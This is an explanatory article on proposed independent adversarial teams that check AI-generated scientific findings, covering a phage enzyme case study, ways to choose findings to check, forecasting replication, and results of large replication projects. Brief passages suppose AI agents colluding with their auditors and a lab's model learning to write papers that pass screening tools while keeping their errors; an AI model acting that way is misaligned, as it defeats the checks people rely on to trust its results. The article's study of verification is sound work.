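# Independent adversarial replication teams for checking AI-generated scientific findings

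## What the teams would do and why they are proposed

Independent adversarial replication teams are a proposed kind of scientific institution. They would be standing groups, paid by someone other than the AI companies, that try to find out whether AI-generated findings are wrong. A finding counts as AI-generated here if an AI system did most of the searching, analysis or proof, whoever signs the paper. The teams would rerun analyses, repeat experiments, look for mistakes and publish the results. No one appears to have set up such a team for the sciences as a whole. Parts of the idea have a track record in replication projects, in auditing, and in the red teams of intelligence agencies, which attack a plan or judgement from outside the group that made it. Most of the evidence on whether the teams would work has to come from those parts.

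### One finding, from claim to verdict

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) is a convenient test case. On 23 September the company announced that agents running its AI model Claude had found an undescribed enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, much like the row that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the agents were given a single brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for undescribed reverse transcriptase systems, and worked on it for 21.5 hours across 949 sessions without human input.

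Suppose a replication team took this on. The facts about the finding below are real and the team is not.

The team would begin by splitting the announcement into separate claims, because each could fail independently. The easiest to test is that the pattern exists. According to Anthropic's preprint, the arrays hold between 3 and 21 copies of a short repeat, and none has the cas genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby. A team member would rerun Anthropic's analysis on the same genomes and check whether the counts match. Launching 949 new agent sessions would be a poor substitute, since the agents would probably take different steps the second time. The team therefore needs the record of the first run, which it might not get. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 AI research systems, mostly in computing, and found that 83 percent release their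 code but only 38 percent release the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

A second member asks how much the pattern depends on Anthropic's choices, such as how similar two stretches of DNA must be to count as copies. The member also asks how often a row like this would appear beside an arbitrary phage gene. The agents scored 3,564 candidate partner families and filed 19 reports for human review, which created many opportunities for a pattern to appear by chance, so the team would ask to see the other 18 reports too.

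Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In one *Staphylococcus* phage, these made up up to 8 percent of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, a figure the company took from published data. A laboratory with no tie to Anthropic would then infect fresh bacteria and repeat the measurement.

None of this tests the claim that the system was new, which somebody has to check with people who work on such enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that an expert at the University of Copenhagen, whose team had been sharing its research with Claude, said the finding matched their work. Anthropic denies having learned from those conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

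The team would publish a separate verdict on each claim, with Anthropic's reply attached. It might report that the repeats hold up under every sensible definition, that the RNAs appeared in the second laboratory at a lower level, and that priority is in dispute. It would also have to report that nobody has shown the enzyme to be active, as the preprint acknowledges. Readers deciding whether to build on the work would learn more from these separate verdicts than from a single pass or fail.

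### What each check can reveal

A team would first attempt a *reproduction*, which means running the original analysis again on the original data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. This catches coding errors, lost data and figures that no analysis produced. It can't catch a bad method, because repeating the same method on the same data gives the same result.

Varying the definitions was a *robustness test*, which means analysing the original data in other defensible ways to see whether the conclusion holds. Zimmer (2026), writing in The New York Times, describes results from SCORE, a large project that tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. When its researchers reran the original code on the data of 143 papers, about 9 percent of the results came out completely different. In another exercise, they gave each of 100 papers to at least five teams, who analysed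 the original data by their own methods. All the teams got roughly the original result in only about 57 percent of cases. The two exercises used different numbers of papers and different measures of agreement, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that a result can remain in considerable doubt even after a successful reproduction. Because a robustness test reuses the original data, it can still miss problems such as contaminated samples, which would affect every reanalysis.

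Only a *replication*, which tests the same claim with newly collected data or a new experiment, can overcome that limitation. It can expose a fluke, a contaminated reagent or an effect that appears in only one laboratory. Replicating a paper also typically reveals details it left unspecified, as Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) note in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. But two laboratories can measure the same RNAs and still be wrong in the same way about what they do. A failed replication is also ambiguous, since the second laboratory may have made a mistake in the experiment. From this old problem, Lovén (2026) concludes in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* that verification is strongest for closed computational claims and weakens as a claim comes to depend on tacit skill or interpretation.

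### What makes a check adversarial and independent

A check is adversarial when the checkers are assigned to find out how a result fails and get credit for doing so. The term describes their assignment more than their temperament. Unlike a colleague who comments on a draft to improve it, an adversarial checker works out what would have to be true for the paper to be wrong, then investigates whether it is true.

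People paid to find failures may find them even where there are none. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team that would replicate papers on AI safety, compares searching for bad papers to searching for haunted houses, where investigators return with a convincing story whether or not there are ghosts. The plan treats a failed replication as no less open to doubt than the paper it tested. That seems right, and it means an adversarial team has to document its failed replications as fully as it expects others to document their successes. The team also has to be able to publish that a finding held up without the work being considered a waste.

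Independence means that the checker loses nothing by publishing an awkward answer. A team can depend on an AI lab for money, but also for data, tools, access to a model or its members' next jobs. If the model that made a finding also checks it, the check may miss the same errors the model missed the first time. Anthropic's search included a check of this sort, in which one agent ran each task and another reviewed it. Google has gone further. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) introduces an automated audit for AI-generated papers alongside the company's own autonomous research system. Such checks may well catch mistakes, but the lab runs them and decides what to do with the results.

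Peer reviewers are usually independent, and some are adversarial enough, but they mostly read the manuscript and judge whether it is coherent. They seldom run its code, let alone repeat its lab experiments. An open-data badge doesn't guarantee that a paper's results can be reproduced either. Lovén cites a check of one journal issue whose articles carried such badges, in which only one article in fourteen could be fully reproduced.

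Safety testing of AI models is also different from replication. It examines how a model behaves, for instance whether it will help somebody build a weapon. A model could pass every such test and still report a false finding, such as a row of repeats that doesn't exist.

### The argument for the teams

The first reason for proposing the teams is that AI has made findings easier to produce but has done much less to make them easier to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how microbiologist José Penadés and his group spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Given the same problem, the company's Co-Scientist agent returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the top one was the group's own unpublished answer. Penadés could recognise it as right because his group had already done the slow lab work. Growing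 cells to test a hypothesis takes just as long when the hypothesis comes from AI.

The strength of this argument depends on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that in mathematics and program search a computer can verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, while in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The argument is therefore weakest for proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, where a program has verified every step, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced theorem. It is much stronger for findings about enzymes. Lovén claims more generally that the cost of producing plausible but unreproducible work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. This is believable, but Lovén gives no figures for either cost.

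Submission counts offer indirect support. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports that arXiv, the preprint server for mathematics, physics and computing, received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026, over twice the 2020 level. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026) lists 2,980,812 submissions from 1991 to 12 March 2026, so one month at the new rate adds about 1 percent to the total. Submissions to journals are also growing, most sharply at the smallest ones. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 rose 81 percent at journals that had been getting fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20 percent at those getting more than 1,500.

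These are counts of papers, though, and nobody seems to have counted AI-generated findings. The Scholarly Kitchen warns that the pattern it reports proves nothing by itself and is consistent with legitimate growth. Some of the alarm may also come from how papers are dated. The blogger paulgp shows that indexing arXiv papers by the date of their last update creates a false surge, and that with the dates corrected, annual growth in economics rose only from 14 to 19 percent. The flood of AI-generated findings is inferred from rising totals and cheap tools, and that inference is probably fair in computer science and shakier elsewhere.

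Few people now check scientific papers, and they can no longer rely on skimming. Data & Society describes arXiv moderators who once skimmed abstracts but now face polished, citation-laden papers that only careful reading reveals to be empty. arXiv's rejection rates have climbed sharply since 2023. Some reviewers also have AI write their reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a text detector over the submissions and reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. It classed 15,899 reviews, 21 percent of the total, as entirely AI-written, and found some AI involvement in over half. The submissions showed less AI use, with 61 percent classed as mostly human-written and 9 percent as more than half AI text.

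Pangram sells the detector, which is a reason for caution, but when Emi ran it on reviews from 2022 as a control, it flagged no fully human review as fully AI-generated. The figure is from a year ago and covers one conference in the field most exposed to AI. Emi also found that reviewers gave higher scores in reviews that contained more AI text, and concludes that they are using AI to judge papers as well as to write the reviews. That may be so, but the same pattern would appear if generous or hurried reviewers were also the most likely to use AI. In either case, fewer than three people may have thought about a paper that received three reviews.

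Scientists who rely on AI may lose the ability to check it, or never acquire it, a risk that Google DeepMind raises for new generations of researchers. Some versions of the proposal therefore reserve places for checking done without AI tools, under rules that specify which tools are excluded. So far, this loss of ability has been predicted more than measured in science.

If all of that is true, science needs more checking by people able to do it. The case for standing teams outside the labs also requires a premise about incentives. Lovén draws one from finance, where credit-rating agencies took fees from the firms they rated and gave ratings that failed during the boom in complex products. Lovén therefore proposes a rule that those being certified should not pay the certifier.

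### Who has called for them, and who disagrees

The most explicit calls come from AI safety research, where the findings are about AI but mostly produced by people. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that the backers of any major safety claim commission at least one "independent, hostile replication", and that independent verification bodies be rewarded at least as much as original discovery. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers from the field and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample is very small and had only one coder, but even the confidence interval's upper limit of 27.8 percent would make the practice uncommon. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* comes closest to an actual team. Its author had applied for funding and planned a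 summer pilot, with full-time posts to follow.

Lovén proposes treating verification for science at large as a commons, with many overlapping accreditors, money from funders, and periodic audits of the accreditors. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a hypothetical market that withholds an AI scientist's full payment until an independent laboratory has reproduced the experiment, and warns that the AI agents proposing findings could collude with those auditing them. Outside experts reviewed several AI findings case by case in 2026, but no one has tried the full proposal of a standing, adversarial team that takes no money from the labs and works on AI-generated findings across fields.

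*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) linked AI assistance to detecting fewer major errors, which casts some doubt on the rival view that automated checking will suffice. Brodeur and Barbarioli, who both co-wrote that study, had earlier set out a plan for automated replication infrastructure in *The Replication Engine*.

A commenter argued to the AI safety plan's author that ordinary scientific competition will sort true findings from false ones, because any result that matters enough attracts critics without anyone paying them. The author replied that by then other research already relies on the result. The enzyme finding gives the commenter some support, because biologists were publicly disputing its priority and importance within days of the announcement. But it was also the first result from a famous company's new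 laboratory, and the reported objections did not address whether another laboratory would get the same RNA measurements.

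## Choosing which findings to check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent came with a complete machine-checked proof, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days, three proofs had been removed and 14 others had needed repairs. A replication team checking one paper a week would need almost 14 years for this release alone, so it has to choose which papers to check.

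A replication team could choose findings at random, which would let it estimate how often AI-generated findings are wrong. It could choose the findings that would do the most damage if they were wrong. Or it could check the most doubtful ones, to catch more errors for the same effort. These aims conflict. If a team checks only suspicious findings and 60 percent of them fail, it has learned very little about AI-generated findings in general, although people will probably quote the figure as if it applied to all of them.

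### What a check is worth

A simple formula covers the second aim, preventing costly mistakes:

value of a check = (p × d × L) − c

Here p is the team's estimate, before the check, of the probability that the finding is wrong, and d is the probability that the check exposes the error if there is one. L is the part of the loss from acting on the error that a timely warning could still prevent, and c is the cost of the check in staff time and materials. The three findings below and their numbers are invented.

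| Finding | p | d | L | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compound slows lung scarring in mice; a company is about to pay for a trial | 0.3 | 0.7 | $20 million | $500,000 | $3.7 million |
| A tutoring app raises exam scores; a school district is about to buy it | 0.5 | 0.8 | $2 million | $50,000 | $750,000 |
| A songbird sings lower near motorways; one laboratory plans a follow-up | 0.9 | 0.9 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $1,200 |

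The compound ranks first and the songbird last, the reverse of their order by suspicion. The songbird finding is almost certainly wrong and barely worth checking. A team short of money should rank findings by value per dollar instead. The app then comes first, with a gain of $15 for each dollar spent, compared with $7.40 for the compound. If the team had ten findings like the app, it would do better to spend its $500,000 on those than on the compound.

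The ranking is only as accurate as the guesses behind it. If the finding about the compound had a 3 percent chance of being wrong instead of 30, the check would lose $80,000. The formula also ignores the harm done when a check wrongly fails a sound finding. If that happens to one sound finding in ten, and abandoning the compound would forfeit $30 million in benefits, the expected harm is 0.7 × 0.1 × $30 million, or $2.1 million. That would cancel more than half the value of the check.

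### What fifty random checks buy

Suppose a team draws 50 findings at random from a complete list and 15 of them, or 30 percent, fail. The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for the failure rate in the whole list runs from about 19 to 44 percent. That would be enough to refute a lab's claim that its error rate is 5 percent, but not to distinguish a true rate of 30 percent from one of 40 percent. With 200 checks and 60 failures, the interval narrows to between 24 and 37 percent, so four times the work roughly halves the uncertainty.

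The interval covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the checks. If the checks catch 60 percent of wrong findings and wrongly fail 5 percent of sound ones, a 30 percent failure rate means that about 45 percent of the findings are wrong. The failure rate also depends on how the team defines failure. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) applied thirteen measures of success to one set of replications and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, a wider spread than the sampling error in the example. A team therefore has to choose its definition before it draws the sample.

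Random sampling is a poor way to catch any particular mistake. A sample of 50 of OpenAI's 722 papers would have a 7 percent chance of including any given flawed paper. Random sampling also requires a list of AI-generated findings, and no one keeps one.

### Replication value

The best-developed published method for choosing which findings to replicate comes from psychology. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) defines a claim's *replication value* as the value of knowing whether it is true, V, multiplied by the current uncertainty about it, U, which runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (even odds). Before a replication, the claim is worth V × (1 − U), because nobody can make full use of a claim they doubt. A perfect replication would remove the doubt and raise the claim's worth to V, a gain of V × U. Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of perfect information.

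Real replications are never perfect, so this overstates the gain. Isager and colleagues therefore use the score only to rank candidates, and warn that a score twice as high doesn't make a study twice as important to replicate. They leave the quality and cost of the replication out of the score, to be considered afterwards. If the doubt comes from a bad experimental design, repeating that design won't remove the doubt, however high the score.

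Their U differs from the p in the formula above. A claim that is 90 percent likely to be wrong has a high p but a low U, since people are already fairly sure about it. Which measure is better depends on who already knows that the claim is probably wrong. If everyone who might act on the songbird finding already disbelieves it, L is close to zero and there is no point in checking. If only the team has noticed the problem, documenting a failure to replicate could be very valuable.

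Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025) later turned the idea into a formula in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*. They estimate value by citations per year and uncertainty by one over the square root of the sample size, then multiply the two. They add one to a paper's age to avoid dividing by zero, so a three-year-old paper with 40 citations and 100 participants scores 10 × 0.1, or 1. With 25 participants it would score 2. They propose assembling a set of candidates, scoring them all, reading the top scorers closely and only then choosing one.

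To test the score, they compared 167 psychology studies that researchers had chosen to replicate with 4,071 others. The median score was 1.01 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. They acknowledge that this is weak support. It shows that replicators tend to pick small, much-cited studies, but not whether that is a good way to choose.

The score would work badly for new AI-generated findings. A finding announced yesterday has no citations, so it scores zero when a check could prevent the most waste. Sample size is also misleading. Anthropic's agents searched so many protein clusters that the score would rate their enzyme system as nearly certain, even though the pattern could be due to chance. A mathematical proof has no sample size. A team could keep the multiplication but change the inputs, replacing citations with planned spending and sample size with the number of analyses attempted,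 as a sign of doubt, though nobody has tested this version.

### Forecasting which findings will fail

Selecting findings by suspicion requires a way to tell which ones are doubtful before checking them. One way is a prediction market, in which people trade a contract that pays out only if a finding replicates. If a one-dollar contract trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of replication at about 70 percent.

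Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave researchers $50 each to trade on replications of 28 well-known psychology experiments. Prices implied that 70 percent would replicate, and 57 percent did. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.69. In pooled data from earlier markets, the correlation was 0.58, and prices were also too optimistic, by 14 percentage points. A team that used such prices without correcting for this optimism would underestimate the chance that a finding fails to replicate.

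People also predicted replication fairly well on a larger scale. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, part of the SCORE project, some participants traded on whether claims from 3,000 papers would replicate, and others discussed the claims in structured groups. Both methods had an AUC of 0.76 when compared with 37 actual replications. AUC is the chance that a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that failed, and guessing scores 0.5. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found that the three automated systems built for the same project could not separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

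Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe hybrid markets of people and machines that they ran in April 2023. They trained simple trading programs on 402 past replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. They held out 30 further SCORE replications whose results were still unpublished, five from each of six fields. The programs traded for 12 hours alongside researchers, who had $25 to spend on each claim. Altogether 97 researchers took part. Three fields also had markets with human traders only.

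The table gives the average gap between the final price and the outcome, counting a replication as 1 and a failure as 0. A smaller gap is better, and a price of 0.5 on every finding would score 0.5.

| Field | Programs only | Hybrid | Humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Sociology | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Psychology | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Marketing | 0.43 | 0.49 | not run |
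| Political science | 0.48 | 0.39 | not run |
| Education | 0.46 | 0.49 | not run |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets consistently matched or beat the alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the psychology row. A group review, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026; the first name is a pseudonym), found a worse problem, which is that the programs on their own had priced all 30 claims as likely to replicate. Since 17 of them did, the programs were right 17 times without identifying a single failure. The hybrid markets were right 16 times. In the three fields with human-only markets, the humans' prices fell on the correct side of 0.5 for 9 of 15 claims, compared with 8 for the programs and 7 for the hybrid markets. With five claims per field, these differences could easily be chance.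 At best, the experiment shows that adding people to a weak model led to some claims being priced as unlikely to replicate, when the model alone had priced none that way.

Newer automated methods have done better, though not reliably. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, ran a public contest in three rounds. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers scored them by the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time earns 0.25. In the first round, ten teams assessed 132 claims and none beat 0.25, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). The organisers then released the first round's outcomes for training. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that all 15 teams in the second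 round beat 0.25 on 130 new claims. A preprint on those two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, puts the median AUC at 0.53 in the first and 0.66 in the second. Both are below the human forecasters' 0.76, though the humans assessed different claims.

The final round moved to research on health behaviour, and only 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline on its 41 claims. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams had got used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. Their rankings were more reliable than their probabilities. Of the fifth of claims the teams trusted most, 61 percent replicated, compared with 29 percent of the fifth they trusted least. All these results use each team's best entry, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

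The ranking matters most for choosing targets. About 54 percent of all claims in the last round failed, so 50 random checks would have found around 27 failures. Fifty checks at the failure rate of the least trusted fifth would have found around 35. In the second round, the same comparison gives 23 and 34. This is a useful gain for almost no money if it carries over to AI-generated findings. It might not, because the entrants trained on social and behavioural studies conducted by people, and errors in AI-written biology or mathematics may show different signs.

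Another inexpensive way to identify suspect findings is to have a model redo the analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tried this on 180 published studies and propose it as a screening tool. A mismatch would be a reason to look closer, whichever analysis turned out to be wrong.

### How labs could game each rule

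Checking a random sample of findings estimates the error rate only for the list the sample was drawn from. Suppose a lab's model produces 1,000 findings, 300 of them wrong, and the lab releases the 100 it trusts most, 5 of them wrong. Random checks on the released findings would correctly put their error rate near 5 percent, but a university using the same model without the lab's filter would face an error rate of 30 percent.

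Labs already select which findings to present. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called "a selection of ten results", and Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had paid to attempt without success. For the October release, the company did say how many problems the model had received, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A replication team could ask labs to register each run before its outcome is known and then sample from that register, though whether this works depends on how much control the labs keep over what they submit.

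Every term in the expected-value formula can be manipulated to change which findings get checked. A lab could split one important finding into several papers with small stakes. A rival could exaggerate the stakes to provoke a check. Isager and colleagues point out that researchers could inflate a study's score by posting links to it, or by influencing the prediction market used to estimate uncertainty. The worst incentive comes from d, the chance that a check succeeds, and c, its cost. A lab that withholds its data and logs lowers d and raises c, so its finding drops down the list. A team should therefore rank findings as if the lab had supplied everything, then publish the lab's refusal if it doesn't provide the records.

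Checking the papers that look suspicious may be the easiest rule to game, because an AI system can rewrite a paper many times. The entrants in the replication contest worked from the claim's wording, effect size and p-value, and from details of the article. A lab that knew which features triggered a check could generate fifty versions of an analysis and publish the one that looked least suspicious. This could also happen unintentionally. If the lab's model learned to write papers that passed the public screening tools, it would remove the suspicious features but might leave the errors in place.

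Keeping the screening method secret would help for a while. It would be more effective to spend part of the budget on checking randomly chosen findings that the screen has passed as safe, and to choose them only after the lab has committed to its files. If these findings start to fail as often as the ones the screen flags as suspicious, the screen has stopped working and the team needs a new one. The team should report the random checks separately, because mixing them with the targeted ones would distort the estimate of the error rate.

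## Re-running analyses and repeating experiments

Once a team has chosen a finding, it has to obtain the data and materials, decide what would count as success, rerun the original analysis, vary it, repeat the experiment, hear the authors' reply and publish. Researchers have done this hundreds of times with findings made by people. Their records show that the work often stalls before anyone has tested anything.

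### The procedure and where it breaks

The most detailed record comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project's members planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. They never started 117 of the other 143.

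The project's first difficulty was getting data and materials. Data were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. Authors supplied raw data or summaries for another 58, and no data for the remaining 131. No paper described an experiment fully enough for another laboratory to design a repeat without asking questions. For 32 percent of the experiments, the authors gave no help or never replied. One group agreed to share a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries a gene into cells, but the institutions still hadn't finalised the legal agreement after more than a year, so the project made its own plasmid.

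Before testing anything, the team writes down what it will do and which result it will count as success. The cancer project used Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the experiment starts. This discourages people from objecting to a method only after they see a result they dislike, but some still do. In a repeat of a study on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, reviewers of the plan raised no concern about using some different cell lines. When the results were non-significant, reviewers suggested that the cell lines might explain this and wanted the result labelled "inconclusive". The team discussed the possibility in its paper but refused the label.

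The plan also sets the sample size. Teams usually calculate how many animals or people they would need to detect the effect the original paper reported. If that effect was exaggerated, the repeat will be too small to detect the real one. Planning for the smallest effect that would still matter is safer but more expensive.

Reproduction is the quickest step if the authors have shared both data and code, and AI models can increasingly attempt it on their own. Without the code, the checker has to guess how the authors cleaned the data and which cases they dropped. A mismatch may then come from a wrong guess rather than a mistake in the paper.

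The robustness test has a different weakness. An adversarial checker who tries a hundred variations can nearly always find one that makes a finding disappear. The team should therefore either list its variations before running any of them or give the data to several analysts who don't see each other's work. Either way, it should report every result.

Repeating the experiment takes the most time. In the cancer project, papers that went through the whole process took 197 weeks on average, including 90 weeks from the start of the experiments to the delivery of the data. The protocols had passed expert review, yet only 25 of the 76 experiments the project started ran without changes. One experiment required at least 80 percent of the tumour cells to carry a working marker gene. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80 percent and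 stopped when the costs had risen too far. This left the original claim untested, and a replication team needs to record that outcome separately from a failed replication.

The authors then get a chance to answer. A team needs to set a deadline for this, since an author who dislikes the report has reason to delay, and it should publish the answer next to its own account. The cancer project had less trouble publishing than it might have, because the journal had committed itself in advance. The journal accepted 17 of the 18 completed studies, and the project posted the other as a preprint. The project also published what it had from 11 papers on which it couldn't finish the planned work. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, it had stopped work on four of those papers without any experimental outcome. Without such a record, another laboratory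 could spend money on the same experiments and run into the same problems.

### What the large projects found

SCORE, the social and behavioural sciences programme whose forecasting work was discussed earlier, is unusual because it measured reproduction, robustness and replication separately.

Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that researchers looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them for only 24 percent. They then tested 143 papers and reproduced the original numbers at least approximately for 74 percent and precisely for 54 percent. When the authors had shared both data and code, the figures were 91 and 77 percent. When the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, the figures were 38 and 11 percent. Many apparent problems with the findings may therefore come from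 missing data or code.

The robustness figures come from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Only 34 percent of the reanalyses of the 100 papers found an effect within 0.05 of a standard deviation of the original. The 57 percent mentioned earlier is the share of reanalyses that came within 0.2, not the share of papers on which every analyst agreed. Conclusions matched the original more often than effect sizes did. Of the reanalyses, 74 percent reached the same conclusion, 24 percent were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2 percent found the opposite effect.

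Researchers have measured replication rates in several fields, and the table compares SCORE's with those of three other projects. A repeat passes the test in the third column if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. It passes the test in the last column if the original estimate falls inside the repeat's 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the repeat's data.

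| Project | Repeats compared | Significant, same direction | Original estimate inside repeat's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% | 47% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 effects | 43% | 18% |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2026 | 45 experiments | 20% | not used |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | 29% |

The psychology figures come from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated studies from three journals, using the original materials where it could get them. 97 percent of the original studies had reported significant results. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications, and the researchers judged that 39 percent of the effects had replicated.

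*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 50 experiments that the cancer project completed. The table covers only the positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers. If the original results had been accurate, about 87 percent of the repeats should have been significant. The median effect was 85 percent smaller in the repeats. Null results replicated better, with 12 of 15 meeting most of the criteria. Only 12 percent of the animal repeats were significant, compared with 54 percent of the cell repeats, but the difference seems to have come from the animal studies' smaller original effects.

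Both projects repeated work from selected journals or highly cited papers. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) instead sampled widely from papers by Brazilian laboratories that used one of three common methods: a cell survival test, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze for measuring anxiety in rodents. The coordinators assigned each of 60 experiments to three laboratories and didn't tell them which paper it came from. In total, 56 laboratories completed 143 of the 180 planned repeats. A committee that couldn't see the results then excluded 53, for reasons such as straying from the protocol or using too few samples. That left 90 repeats of 45 experiments, with success rates from 20 to 44 percent depending on the criterion. Some repeats had less statistical power than planned because their measurements varied more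 than the originals had. Among the 35 experiments with adequate power, the rates were still only 26 to 38 percent.

SCORE had the largest and statistically strongest set of repeats. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covers 274 claims from 164 papers, and the median repeat had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Repeats were significant in the original direction for 55 percent of claims, or 49 percent when counted by paper. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeats. Availability still affected the sample, since researchers began work on only 198 of 1,500 eligible papers.

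The shrinking effects are the most consistent result across the four projects, and some shrinkage would happen even in honest research. Researchers who select results for being large or significant tend to select ones inflated by chance, and a second measurement won't have the same inflation. This could be worse for AI-generated findings such as Anthropic's enzyme system, which agents selected from thousands of candidates. The replication rates shouldn't be applied to AI-generated findings, because none of the projects sampled any.

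### A standing organisation for replication

Each of those projects covered a fixed set of papers. The Institute for Replication, which the economist Abel Brodeur founded in 2022, is ongoing and is the closest existing model for a standing team. It began with recent papers from leading journals in economics and political science and has since added other fields. Brodeur also led the study comparing human and AI-assisted teams.

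Volunteers do most of the checking because the institute's central staff is small. Some take on a paper that the institute has matched to their expertise. Others attend its Replication Games, one-day events where small teams each work on a paper from their own field. They first run the authors' code and look for errors in it, then try other defensible analyses. The institute sends the resulting report to the original authors and publishes it with their response in a discussion paper series. Volunteers can remain anonymous, which matters to a junior researcher checking the work of someone who may later review their job application. They also become co-authors of the papers that combine many of these checks.

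In one such paper, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues report on 110 studies. The volunteers reproduced more than 85 percent of the results by running the code. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting trivial ones such as a missing software package. Rerunning code can miss such errors because flawed code usually produces the same flawed number again, so somebody also has to read it. About 70 percent of the robustness checks supported the original result.

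A replication team could copy most of this, including the right of reply and the option of anonymity, but the approach would be harder to apply to laboratory work. The institute can do so much with volunteers because many economics journals require authors to post data and code, and because a day is long enough to find a mistake in a regression. A one-day event is too short to infect bacteria, grow them and measure their RNA reliably.

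### Why "significant or not" is a poor verdict

In the original study of the hypothetical tutoring app from the earlier example about choosing targets, 25 pupils used the app and 25 didn't. The users scored 6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 11.5) on an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. A replication team repeats the study with 100 pupils in each group and finds a gain of 2.5 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.3 to 5.3).

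| Criterion | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The repeat is significant in the same direction | −0.3 to 5.3 includes zero | Failed |
| The repeat's estimate lies inside the original's interval | 2.5 is between 0.5 and 11.5 | Replicated |
| The original's estimate lies inside the repeat's interval | 6 is above 5.3 | Failed |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, even though the original result was statistically significant and the repeat result wasn't. Their estimates differ by 3.5 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 9.7, so chance could easily account for the difference.

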